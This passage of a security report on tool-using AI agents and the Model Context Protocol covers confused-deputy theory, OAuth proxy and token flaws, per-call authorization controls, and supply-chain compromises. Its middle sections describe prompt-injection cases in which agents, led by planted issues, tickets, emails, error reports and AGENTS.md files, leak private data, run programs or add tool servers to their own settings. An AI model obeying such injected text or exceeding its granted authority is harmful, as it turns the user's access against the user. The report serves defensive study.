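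Let *C* be the set of effects that the grant permits and κ(*c*) the set listed in the contract for call *c*. The monitor allows *c* only if κ(*c*) ⊆ *C*. If the contract is true, every effect of an allowed call is in κ(*c*) and therefore in *C*. The proofs rely mainly on this argument, which doesn't depend on why the model made the call.

Suppose a document contains an instruction to copy the summary to Bob. If the grant names only Alice, the contract for a message to Bob falls outside it, and the monitor refuses the call. If the grant names both Alice and Bob, the document may lead the agent to send Bob the summary. Injected text can influence which permitted effects occur, but it can't add new ones.

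Wei and Xiong prove five main results:

| Result | Main assumptions |
| --- | --- |
| An agent can't pass on more authority than the original grant contains | Grants are signed, and a monitor checks every effect |
| Text that the agent reads can't widen the grant | The same, and contracts list every effect |
| Every effect that occurs is within the grant | The same as for the previous result |
| Several agents that share a task can't together exceed its budget, even if they retry calls | A shared ledger reserves the amount before each call and counts a retry only once |
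| Restrictions survive when a request passes between protocols | Each check meets the conditions above, and messages carry the restrictions and data labels intact |

The budget result covers only one task. Someone who splits a goal into *n* tasks could spend *n* times the limit unless another budget covers all of them.

If the coding assistant were granted only the authority to read issues, read the private code and post replies, the stranger could not use it to make edits. The monitor would refuse an edit whatever the issue contained, even if the repository token allowed it. Replies are harder to control. Wei and Xiong's model labels anything derived from private data and requires permission to release it. But a useful reply, such as "our own code has the same bug", is also derived from the private code, so the developer would have to permit some release. The stranger's issue could still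 influence what the assistant included.

The assumption about contracts is the hardest to satisfy. For a third-party service whose code nobody else can see, an auditor would have to assemble the contract from the vendor's descriptions, observed behaviour and whatever code is available. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that such contracts are "assembled, not proven". Wei and Xiong also assume that signers are honest, although the signer may be the server's operator or an auditor the operator has authorized. A false contract would break the guarantee without any visible sign.

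The assumption that a monitor checks every effect is also hard to meet, because a single service without a monitor leaves a gap. MCP messages currently have no standard fields for the labels that the last result requires. Wei and Xiong specify the system but haven't measured it in operation. Their guarantee also can't cover an operator who uses the developer's stored token when no agent is running, because those effects don't come from a call that the monitor could refuse.

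## When is an agent, or a tool server, a confused deputy?

An operator who misuses the developer's stored token can do the same damage as a stranger who gets the developer's assistant to edit the private code. But only the stranger's attack relies on a confused deputy, and a remedy for one case may not prevent the other.

### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an accident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, sat in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. To learn which features of the language people used, Tymshare's staff had the compiler write statistics to a file in SYSX and gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

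The company also kept its billing records in SYSX. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and the output replaced the billing records.

Hardy found a problem with each obvious fix. The compiler couldn't refuse every file outside the user's directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't refuse everything in SYSX, because some callers had legitimate access to that directory. Banning only the billing file would have left the other sensitive files there unprotected. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody gave the compiler the extra licence.

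Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It was supposed to use its own licence to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority applied to each write. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between the two, so that an attempt to write debugging output over the billing file would fail. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and files were not the only things that needed protecting. Hardy preferred capabilities, which would let the user give the compiler a reference to the output file instead of its name.

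### A test for confused deputies

Hardy's case suggests three conditions. A program is a confused deputy when:

1. it has authority that another party lacks;
2. that party supplies the request, or the name of the thing the request acts on; and
3. nothing ties the use of the authority to that party's own permission, or to the approval of someone entitled to give it.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a formal definition without the last condition. It requires only that a user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. But the compiler's statistics fit this definition as well as the billing accident does. Ordinary users had no right to write to the statistics file, and the compiler wrote there every time they ran it, as Tymshare intended. Most useful services do things for people who couldn't do them directly. The billing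 accident was wrong because nobody entitled to approve that use of the licence had done so.

Some attacks and errors don't meet the test. Suppose a local server's author has hidden code in it that copies the user's files. The server received its access when the user launched it, and its author decided what it would do, so no outsider had to trick it. Hardy calls this a Trojan horse and treats it as a companion problem. Better checks on callers wouldn't stop it, but a sandbox might. The operator who misuses stored tokens is a similar case. Someone who steals a bearer token doesn't need a deputy, because the token lets them call the service directly. An agent that deletes the wrong file because it misunderstood its user has made an error, but it hasn't served anybody who lacked permission.

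### A proxy that uses one identity for every client

OAuth normally requires each program to register with an authorization server, which gives the program a *client ID*. The login page can then show the user which program is requesting access. This is awkward for MCP because any host may connect to any server, so the protocol allowed clients to register automatically (*dynamic client registration*). Few existing services supported this. Obsidian Security tested 660 authorization servers for *When MCP Meets OAuth* and found that 27 did.

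Many operators therefore built a proxy. Their MCP server lets any client register with it, but it uses a single fixed client ID when it asks the outside service for access. Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists four conditions that together make such a proxy vulnerable:

- The proxy uses a fixed client ID with the outside service's authorization server.
- The proxy lets clients register dynamically.
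- The authorization server leaves a cookie in the user's browser to record consent.
- The proxy doesn't ask the user to approve each client before it sends them on to the outside service.

Suppose the developer connects her assistant through a proxy like this and approves the access. An attacker later registers another client with the proxy and gets her to open a login link for it. The outside service receives the same client ID and finds the cookie from her earlier approval, so it skips the consent page. The proxy then sends a login code to the address the attacker registered. The attacker can exchange that code for a token and use the proxy's tools on her account.

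The developer had approved access for her own assistant, but the outside service could only record her consent under the ID that all the proxy's clients share. The proxy had access to her account. The attacker, who didn't, supplied the request and the return address, and nothing tied the request to a client she had approved.

The guidance requires the proxy to ask for consent itself. It must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check that list before contacting the outside service. Its consent page must name the client, show the scopes it requests, and give the address that will receive the tokens. Cloudflare, which supplies login software for MCP servers, gives developers similar instructions.

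A consent page is not enough if the server doesn't check that the person who consents is also the person who completes the login. Obsidian Security found this flaw in the MCP server of the payments company Square. An attacker could approve their own client, then get a Square user who had connected to the server before to complete the login. One click by that user exposed the account, including transaction history and bank details. Square first restricted the return addresses that new clients could register, but older registrations still worked. Obsidian Security reported this and similar flaws in July and August 2025, and the vendors fixed them in late September. The guidance now also requires a proxy to tie each approval to the browser session in which the user gave it.

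Some of the four conditions were common among the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested. Of these, 114 let an anonymous client register any return address, and 72 didn't show that address on the consent page. The selection of servers was narrow, and these counts don't show how many servers met all four conditions.

The July 2026 version of MCP deprecates dynamic registration, but proxies that still support it can have the same flaw. In the preferred method, a client identifies itself by a web address where it publishes its name and return addresses. An outside service that accepts this method can recognize each client without a proxy in between. Obsidian Security tested 78 MCP authorization servers and found that only 3 supported the method.

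### Tokens issued for another service

Suppose the developer's calendar and her repository server both use her company's login system, and the calendar's operator holds a token for her calendar account. If the repository server accepts that token as proof that she is calling, the operator can read her private code. The repository server is then a confused deputy, because the token proves only that she allowed access to her calendar.

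In *token passthrough*, an MCP server accepts a token without checking that it was the intended recipient and forwards the token to another service. If the caller could have used the token at the other service anyway, forwarding it gives them nothing new. But the MCP server can become a confused deputy if the other service treats the request as the server's own, or as already checked by it, and allows something the caller could not have done directly. Forwarding can also bypass controls, such as rate limits, that depend on a token's intended recipient.

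MCP forbids both mistakes. A server may accept only tokens issued for it and may not pass them on. Model Context Protocol (2025) requires the client to state the server's address when it asks for authorization and again when it requests the token, so that each token has a definite intended recipient, or *audience*. The client must do this even if the authorization server doesn't support the feature, though the address may then have no effect. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) keeps these rules in the July version.

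One unnamed vendor in Obsidian Security's report had broken the rule. Its MCP server gave clients a token that contained the user's name and access key for the system behind the server. The server also lacked a consent page, so an outsider could obtain such a token after one click by the user and then bypass the server.

The July version adds checks on where credentials come from. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that clients must verify which authorization server sent a login response if the response identifies one, and that they may not reuse client credentials at a different authorization server. These rules help keep credentials from reaching the wrong party. They can't help when the stranger's issue leads the developer's assistant to call her repository server, because that call carries her own valid token.

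### Servers that remember a login but not the caller

Some servers log in to an outside service once, keep the credential and use it for every later call. If several programs can reach the server, all of them get the access that the user meant for one. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this "caller identity confusion". (This is not the Huang team that studied file access.) Its examples include servers for Slack and for Amazon's cloud billing data that log in at start-up with powerful credentials and never check which program is calling.

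The team built MCPAuthChecker to find such servers from their source code. It locates where a `tools/call` message starts a particular tool, then follows the possible paths from there to sensitive operations such as running a command, opening a file or contacting another service. On each path, it looks for an authorization check that applies to the current call. A check may rely on an old result, so in unclear cases MCPAuthChecker runs the server, sends it a call and tests whether the operation succeeds without a new authorization.

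Of 6,137 servers, the team judged 2,846 (46.4%) insecure. Their breakdown lists another 2,554 as secure. Those two groups add up to 5,400 servers, and 53% of these were insecure. The insecure servers followed three patterns, with some servers in more than one:

| How the server handles authorization | Servers |
| --- | --- |
| It makes no check | 1,279 |
| It checks once, stores the result and reuses it for later calls | 242 |
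| It checks while running, but relies on state held in memory or makes only partial checks | 1,639 |

The 242 servers that reuse a stored result are the clearest examples of keeping a login without identifying the caller. The 1,279 with no check have a simpler fault, though they can also be confused deputies if they hold credentials. The group of 1,639 is harder to interpret because it includes servers whose checks only "may be inconsistently applied". The headline figure therefore includes more than the problem named in the paper's title.

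MCPAuthChecker seems fairly accurate. In a sample of 100 projects, its authorization analysis found 92.3% of the true cases in Python and 90.1% in JavaScript and TypeScript, with false positive rates below 5%. It is less clear who can reach the servers. The attack assumes that an outsider can send calls to a server after a legitimate user has authorized it. A local server that exchanges messages only with the host that launched it has no other callers, so a stored login doesn't make it a confused deputy in this way. The 46.4% figure is based on how servers are written, and the share of running servers that outsiders could exploit may be much smaller.

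Huang, Dai and colleagues attribute the problem to server developers rather than to the MCP specification. They recommend that a server create a session when a client connects, tie the credential and the client's identity to it, and check each call against that session. But the July 2026 version of MCP has no protocol-level sessions, so a server using that version must identify the caller on each request. MCP's guidance for protecting the data behind a handle is to store it under a user ID taken from the verified token. A server could store its credentials for outside services in the same way.

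### An agent as the deputy

The developer's assistant can also meet all three conditions. It can edit the private code, which the stranger can't do, and the stranger's issue can contain a request for an edit. If the model follows that request and the host makes the call without further checks, the assistant has used the developer's authority for the stranger.

Tymshare's repair would be hard to copy in an agent. Its programmers knew which line of the compiler wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could specify an authority for each. An agent's calls all come from one model, whose context mixes the developer's words with the stranger's. The model could label a call "for the developer", but injected text could influence that label as easily as the call itself.

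*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies three differences from the operating-system case. The model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. The authority is spread across people, agents and services. The harmful request arrives as content in a document or email, not as an explicit call. In the paper's example, a user lets an agent summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a second agent that handles finance, but not the restriction that the task is read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can authenticate the finance agent, but it can't detect that the instruction came from an email or that the user had allowed only a summary.

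*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that passing work between agents makes the problem worse, because developers generally don't train models to question whether a prompt's sender had the authority to make the request. The finance agent treats the first agent's message as an instruction from its user.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, goes further in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* and calls language models "inherently confusable". In SQL injection, an attacker gets a database to run part of a web form's input as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so the database never runs the input. A language model has no such separation and only predicts the next piece of text. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and that designers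 should use ordinary code outside the model to limit what the system can do.

He also endorses a simple rule, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. Under this rule, after the developer's assistant read a stranger's issue, it could do only what the stranger can, such as read public comments and open another issue. The stranger could then gain nothing, but the assistant couldn't do the job the developer gave it, which was to check the private code for the reported bug.

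However, even if anyone can confuse the model, the agent as a whole need not be a confused deputy. The host sits between the model's output and the tools, and it can refuse a call unless someone with the right to approve it has done so. Whether it does depends on the host's software.

### Offering a tool is not the same as allowing a call

In a June audit, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined that question in three public toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. The audit distinguishes two controls. *Capability gating* determines which tools the model can use, where "capability" just means an available function. *Per-call authorization* determines whether a particular call, with its specific values, may go ahead. A support agent may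 need the `issue_refund` tool, but it should not necessarily be able to refund any amount to any account.

LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit all limit the available tools by default, but none checks the values in each call against a policy. LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool the model named, usually check that the arguments have the right form, and run it. LlamaIndex does much the same. Stripe's toolkit restricts the kinds of action and relies on the limits of the user's access key, but it forwards details such as the amount and the customer as the model wrote them. An attacker's account number has the same form as a legitimate one, so a check on form accepts both.

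Developers can add their own approval steps or policies, and Mellafe Zuvic describes the missing check as a design choice that leaves this to them. The audit doesn't report a specific vulnerability in any of the three products. An agent becomes a confused deputy if its developer connects it to tools that change things, lets it read untrusted text and relies on the defaults.

The gap matters more if models often propose unauthorized calls. In a companion test of 27 models, injected text asked for a harmful action and presented it as necessary for the user's task. The mean attempt rate was 60.3% for 12 cheaper models suited to high-volume work and 18.9% for 15 flagship models, though the groups overlapped considerably. GPT-4o mini attempted the call every time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. In a separate comparison of wording, Mistral Large attempted the action in 2.7% of trials when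 the injected text asked for it crudely and in 45.9% when the text tied it to the task.

These are rates of attempts, and the test system stopped every attempt from having real effects. The group means have no confidence intervals. One author wrote all the scenarios, which each lasted a single turn and delivered the injected text in the same way. Mellafe Zuvic grouped the models by price and likely use, without evidence of which ones companies run. The rates suggest that choosing a cheaper model to save money is unwise if nothing checks its calls, but we can't use them to predict how often a particular agent would fail.

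Mellafe Zuvic's proposed control, ScopeGate, is a program between the model and the tools. It contains no language model and applies these rules in order:

1. *Scope.* Refuse any tool that the operator's policy doesn't list.
2. *Authorization.* Refuse a call if a restricted argument, such as the account to pay, is not on the list of permitted values.
3. *Money.* For payments, refuse any amount that is not an ordinary number between zero and a set ceiling.
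4. *Repetition.* If the policy demands it, refuse a call without a trusted key that lets the system recognize repeats.
5. *Default.* Allow a call only if it has passed every check, and refuse it if an error occurs.

The policy must come from the operator and never from model output, even indirectly. Otherwise, text that changed the account in a call could also add the new account to the permitted list.

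The main demonstration used a fixed output in place of a compromised model's. It contained a call to send a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's default path made the change in a mock payment system, but ScopeGate refused the identical call. ScopeGate also refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that had 40 rounds to adapt to its refusals. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in a control test. The prepared attempts had revealed that an earlier prototype accepted an invalid payment amount.

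Mellafe Zuvic says these results hold only for the attacks tried and don't prove that nobody can bypass the check. ScopeGate also doesn't prevent prompt injection or control what the model tells its user. The audit covered only public code, so Stripe's own remote MCP server may make checks that the toolkit lacks.

Payments suit this method because an operator can list the legitimate accounts in advance. Even then, as with Wei and Xiong's grants, injected text could redirect a payment from one approved account to another. A similar policy could let the developer's assistant read only one repository, but an operator could not use a list of permitted values to vet the free text of her public comments.

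## What have prompt injections through tools shown?

Mellafe Zuvic wrote the injected texts for a test system in which no call had real effects. Security researchers also usually wrote the text in the best-known cases outside such tests, and most attacked only accounts they had set up themselves. One team got harmless test code to run at real companies. Only one of the cases below began with an attacker's text on a victim's computer, and monitoring software stopped that attack before any malicious code ran.

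### Instructions in a tool's description

The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. The company's researchers wrote a server with a tool for adding two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a popular coding agent. The tool's description included instructions to read certain files on the user's machine before adding anything. One file contained the settings for the user's other tool servers, which often include credentials, and another contained a private key for logging in to remote machines. The agent read both and sent their contents to the server as part of an ordinary call. Cursor asked the user to confirm that call, but the confirmation window didn't show the call's full contents.

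In another experiment, Invariant Labs connected a trustworthy email server alongside the hostile one. The description of the adding tool now contained a false rule about sending email. When the user asked the agent to email a specific person, it sent the message to the attacker instead. The agent never had to call the adding tool, because reading its description was enough. The user would have seen calls only to the email server, which worked correctly throughout.

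In both demonstrations, the server's author supplied the text, and the agent used the user's authority over files and email. How much the author gains depends on where the server runs. An author whose server runs locally without a sandbox could steal the key without involving the model. If the server is remote or sandboxed, a poisoned description gives its author access to files and accounts they couldn't otherwise reach.

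Invariant Labs listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Zapier, a company that connects online services, among the providers vulnerable to this attack, though both experiments used Cursor. The notice includes no response from any of them. Invariant Labs blamed MCP's excessive trust in tool descriptions and said that any client that doesn't check descriptions or display them properly is at risk.

Hasan and colleagues examined 1,899 open-source servers and found tool poisoning in 5.5% of them, or roughly 100, according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). (This Huang team is separate from the two in earlier sections.) The count doesn't show whether anyone's agent followed the poisoned tools' instructions.

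### Instructions from strangers, delivered by honest servers

An attacker can deliver instructions through a trustworthy server without running one. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) describes a real counterpart to the developer's coding assistant. The researchers set up a GitHub account with a public repository for a simple game and several private repositories. They connected the account to Claude Desktop through GitHub's official MCP server. Then they opened an issue on the public repository, as any GitHub user could, and put instructions in it.

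The account's owner asked the agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched material from the private repositories and published some of it in a pull request (a proposed change) on the public repository. The pull request included the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs noted that many users choose to allow every call and stop watching.

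The agent had followed the stranger's instructions using the account owner's authority, and GitHub's server had received only valid requests. Invariant Labs therefore concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem through server changes alone, and recommended limiting the agent to one repository per session. This limit would have prevented the leak, but it would also prevent the developer's assistant from comparing public bug reports with private code.

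On 13 August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, keys and similar secrets. It presented the feature as a protection against prompt injection but did not describe it as a response to Invariant Labs. Scanning helps when an agent tries to publish an access key, because keys usually have a recognizable format, but it would probably not have caught a salary or a plan to move abroad.

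Other products had similar flaws. Invariant Labs mentions one that Legit Security found in GitLab Duo, a coding assistant from a GitHub competitor. More than a year later, in August 2026, a weakness in Claude Code let text in a GitHub issue reach credentials used by automated builds, according to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code*.

In mid-2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated the same kind of leak from a database. It built a sample customer-support system on Supabase, a database hosting service, and connected Cursor to it through Supabase's MCP server, using a key that bypasses the database's rules about who may see which rows. One support ticket contained a request for the contents of a table of secret tokens. When the developer told the agent to review recent tickets, it read the table and copied the tokens into the ticket, where the customer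 could see them. The customer could only read and write messages on the ticket, but the agent had the developer's authority over the whole database.

Supabase responded by recommending read-only connections and advising developers not to connect agents to production data. It also added text to query results warning the model not to follow instructions in them. A read-only connection would have stopped the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket. The warning is weaker because it is only more text, and the model may still follow the attacker's instructions.

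### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

An outsider can also reach an agent by email. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the employee's messages and documents and adding relevant passages to the model's context. It uses Microsoft's own search rather than an MCP server, but text from an outsider's email still ends up in the same context as private material.

Researchers at Aim Labs discovered a flaw, which they called EchoLeak, that let an email cause Copilot to collect private data and send it to the email's sender. Ravia's (2025) *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the researchers' own account, calls the general problem an "LLM Scope Violation". "Zero-click" means that the employee who received the email didn't have to click a link or open an attachment. According to United Nations University's *The silent threat lurking in Microsoft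 365 Copilot*, the data within reach included emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations. The sender had no access to this data and relied on Copilot's authority to read it.

Microsoft already had defences against this sort of attack, according to *EchoLeak* (2025), a later analysis of the case. One filter looked for injected instructions, another removed links from Copilot's answers, and a browser policy blocked requests to unknown sites. The exploit got past all three. Copilot's page could not contact the attacker's server itself, so in the last step a Microsoft Teams service that the policy allowed sent the data there. The attack therefore used the authority of two Microsoft services in turn.

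Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw was made public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the standard catalogue of software flaws. *EchoLeak* calls this a "real-world" exploit in its full title because it worked against a product that companies were using. There were no known victims, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that Microsoft said no attacker had accessed customers' data.

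Microsoft was better placed to respond than GitHub had been, because it controlled the host, the search and the service that carried the data out, and could close this route on its own. GitHub controlled only the server, while Anthropic made the host and the user decided what to connect.

### A test on other companies' agents

In June 2026 the security company Tenet tested an attack through Sentry, an error-tracking service. Sentry's official MCP server lets coding agents read crash reports. Applications send these reports to an address that websites often expose, so a stranger can submit a false one. Tenet submitted a false report containing an instruction to run a program. When a developer asked an agent to fix the open errors, the agent fetched the report through the MCP server and ran the program on the developer's machine.

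The attack worked on Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, with a success rate of 85% according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Sentry's remote server had no permission to run anything on the developer's machine, but the agent did, and the program it started had the permissions of the developer's own account.

Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. This was a demonstration with harmless code, but it showed that agents in ordinary use would follow a stranger's written instructions to run a program. Tenet also identified 2,388 organizations whose reporting addresses were exposed. We can't calculate a success rate from those two numbers without knowing how many organizations received a false report and had an agent read it.

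### An instruction file that adds a tool server

In the cases so far, a stranger influenced the agent through text that it read during one task. Forever Security reported an attack on 22 October 2026 that could last much longer, because it changed which tool servers the agent would start in future.

Forever Security sells software that monitors AI agents. Its *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes how the software stopped a customer's coding agent as it tried to install a known malicious package. The instruction came from a file called AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder. Developers put files with this name in their projects to tell coding agents how to work there, and agents follow them by design. Such a file therefore has more influence over an agent than a bug report, which the agent is supposed to treat only as information.

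The file was a real attack, and the customer's agent had begun to follow its instructions. Forever Security says it blocked the installation before any code ran. The company then ran the same file with Codex in an isolated virtual machine to see what else would happen.

*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) explains that Codex first added an entry for a new tool server to its own settings. The entry contained the attacker's command. Codex starts every listed server when it launches, and these settings apply to the whole computer, so every later session would run the command, whichever project the user opened. The user had never chosen the server, but it would start with the authority of her account. Deleting the AGENTS.md file afterwards would not remove the entry.

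*AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these attempts used a harmless substitute that opened the calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once.

The researchers wrote a different file for Claude Code, which they found much harder to fool. In this file, they instructed the agent to send its requests to the model through a server they controlled, rather than to add a tool server. Each request carried the user's login token. Claude Code complied in about half of the attempts. Because the two files contained different instructions, the rates don't measure how much safer one agent is than the other.

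Nobody knows how the original file reached the customer's computer. Forever Security showed that a web page could save such a file without a click. It called the download silent, but David cites tests by the news site BleepingComputer in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox displayed a download notification and Brave asked for approval. For the attack to work, the user also has to start an agent in the Downloads folder. According to Markovic, Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there.

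About half of Forever Security's customers had run an agent in Downloads, so the habit doesn't seem rare. But the figure comes from the company's own monitoring and counts customers rather than individual users, so an organization with thousands of employees could be counted because of one of them.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commented on the research, though both advise users to start agents in a project's own folder. Forever Security is too generous to the vendors when it argues that there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch" because an agent that follows an AGENTS.md file is working as designed. A host could keep following such files and still refuse to let the model change the list of tool servers without the user's approval. An agent that edits the settings itself skips the approval that MCP's guidance requires for one-click installation.

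OpenAI had seen a related problem before in a demonstration by NVIDIA, where a compromised software library wrote an AGENTS.md file that got Codex to add unwanted code to a project. OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack added little to the risk of using a compromised library. That reasoning doesn't apply to the Downloads case, where a web page might plant the file on a computer that has no compromised library.

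### How often do agents comply?

A demonstration needs to work only once, whereas benchmarks try many instructions on many models. MCPTox is one of the larger benchmarks for tool poisoning. According to Huang and colleagues, the researchers used 45 live MCP servers with 353 real tools and wrote 1,312 malicious test cases covering ten kinds of risk. They tested 20 models. The most vulnerable, OpenAI's o1-mini, carried out the attack in 72.8% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases.

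The attack didn't necessarily succeed in the 97% of cases where the model didn't refuse, because a model can also ignore the instruction or try to follow it and fail. Both of these models are well over a year old, so their rates describe an earlier generation. More recent tests cover agents that developers were using in 2026, but include fewer kinds of attack. In one test, instructions in README files, which explain how to set up a software project, led agents to send out sensitive data in up to 85% of cases, according to Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026).

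| Where the instruction was | What the researchers tested | How often the attack worked | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool descriptions (MCPTox) | 20 models, 1,312 cases | Up to 72.8% | Huang and colleagues |
| README files, March 2026 | AI coding agents | Up to 85% | Help Net Security |
| Error reports from Sentry, June 2026 | Claude Code, Cursor and Codex | 85% | The Next Web |
| AGENTS.md file, October 2026 | Codex | More than 90% | Markovic |
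| Equivalent file for Claude Code, October 2026 | Claude Code | About 50% | Markovic |

The attacks in the table differ, as do the definitions of success, so the figures don't show that agents became more obedient between MCPTox and October 2026. Figures with "up to" give the worst result in a test, not the average. The Sentry and AGENTS.md figures also come from researchers who had a particular attack to demonstrate, and a company that sells protection has little reason to publish an attack that usually fails. The late-2026 rates show that newer agents were still vulnerable, but they don't measure how often an agent would follow an ordinary attacker's first attempt.

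Mellafe Zuvic's test is better evidence of how much the model matters, because all 27 models faced the same scenarios.

Attack results also depend on the host. Huang and colleagues tried four types of tool poisoning on seven MCP clients. All but Google's Gemini CLI ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and results differed even among those six. Five of the seven had no *static validation*, an automatic check of tool descriptions before the model reads them. Cline and Claude's command-line client displayed the descriptions when the user set up a server, but the descriptions were harder to see once the agent was working.

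Huang and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that the choice of client matters, but not their conclusion that it matters more than the choice of model. They did not vary the model, so they could not compare the two effects, and Mellafe Zuvic's results suggest that varying it could have made a large difference.

They also gave tool poisoning a severity score of 46.5 out of 50, based on ratings for how much damage it can do, how reliably it works, how easy it is to exploit, how many users it affects and how easily attackers can discover it. The score is a judgement about which problems to fix first and does not measure how often attacks happen.

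### Which conditions recur?

The programmer Simon Willison uses "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an outsider steal data: the agent can access private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and can send information out. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, he identified all three in the attack on the private repositories. A few weeks later, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), he found the same combination in Copilot.

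| Case | Outsider's text | Authority the agent used | Way out for the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool poisoning in Cursor | Tool description | The user's files and email account | A call to the attacker's server, or an email |
| GitHub | Public issue | The user's GitHub account | Public pull request |
| Supabase | Support ticket | A key to the whole database | Message on the ticket |
| EchoLeak | Email | The employee's access to Microsoft 365 | A request relayed by a Teams service |
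| Sentry | False error report | The developer's account on her computer | Not needed to run the program |
| AGENTS.md in Codex | Instruction file | The user's account on the computer | Not needed to add the server |

The trifecta fits the first four cases well. In the GitHub and Supabase attacks, the data left through the same service that had delivered the instruction. People use issue trackers and ticket systems to write to each other, so a server that connects an agent to one can supply both the attacker's text and a way to send data out. The agent then needs only one more connection, to private data, to complete the trifecta. In the GitHub case, it needed no other connection because one account covered both the public and private repositories.

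The Sentry and AGENTS.md attacks need only the outsider's text and an agent that can run programs or change its own settings. Removing every way to send data out would not have stopped either agent from taking the first harmful step.

In all six cases, the agent was a confused deputy. None of the attackers needed the user's password. Except in the tool-poisoning experiments, the tool servers and services that supplied the text worked as their operators intended. In the Sentry and AGENTS.md cases, the agent also started a program for the attacker. Once such a program is running under the user's account, it can use that account's authority without another prompt injection.

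## What have compromised packages and vendors shown?

A hostile program can also reach a user's account inside software she installs on purpose, without any model having to read or obey anything. Suppose the developer replaces her remote repository server with a local one whose author she has looked up and decided to trust. The server still needs code from dozens of other people she has probably never heard of.

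### Installing one package means trusting many

Programmers share reusable code as *packages* on public registries, mainly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Most packages need other packages, called *dependencies*, which have dependencies too, and the installer fetches them all. Many local tool servers come from these registries, and a host often downloads a server and its dependencies when launching it.

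All this code runs with the server's authority. An npm package can also contain a script that runs during installation.

For a package *p*, let T(*p*) be the set containing *p*, its dependencies, their dependencies, and so on. This is a closure, like the earlier one for the stranger's possible authority. Anyone who can publish a new version of one package in T(*p*) may be able to run code on the computer of someone who asked only for *p*. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) calculated these sets for npm. Installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, and some popular packages could affect more than 100,000 others. The data end in 2018, so current numbers will differ.

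The risk of losing control of an account grows with the number of maintainers. If each of 39 maintainers independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing control of an account during a year, the chance of at least one loss would be 1 − 0.999³⁹, or about 3.8%.

An attacker can sometimes get the right to publish a package without breaking into an account. In 2018 event-stream, an npm package for handling streams of data, had around two million downloads a week. Its author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it and gave the publishing rights to a volunteer who offered to maintain it. In September the volunteer added a new dependency, which later received code to steal from users of Copay, a bitcoin wallet. Copay included the dependency because it relied on event-stream, though its developers had chosen neither the dependency nor the volunteer. Nobody reported the malicious code until November.

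The malicious code was meant to work only inside Copay, so the download count vastly overstates the number of people at risk. The same caution applies to download and installation counts in the cases involving agents.

### Nx and the agents already on the machine

Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects, had several million downloads a week when an attacker published malicious versions of it on 26 August 2025. The attack began with a flaw in one of the project's automated workflows, which let an outsider's proposed change run code with the workflow's permissions. The workflow was a confused deputy, though it contained no language model. The attacker used its permissions to reach another workflow, which held the token for publishing Nx on npm.

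The malicious versions were available for a few hours. When a developer installed one, a script ran under her account, collected GitHub tokens, npm tokens and login keys, and uploaded them to a new public repository in her GitHub account.

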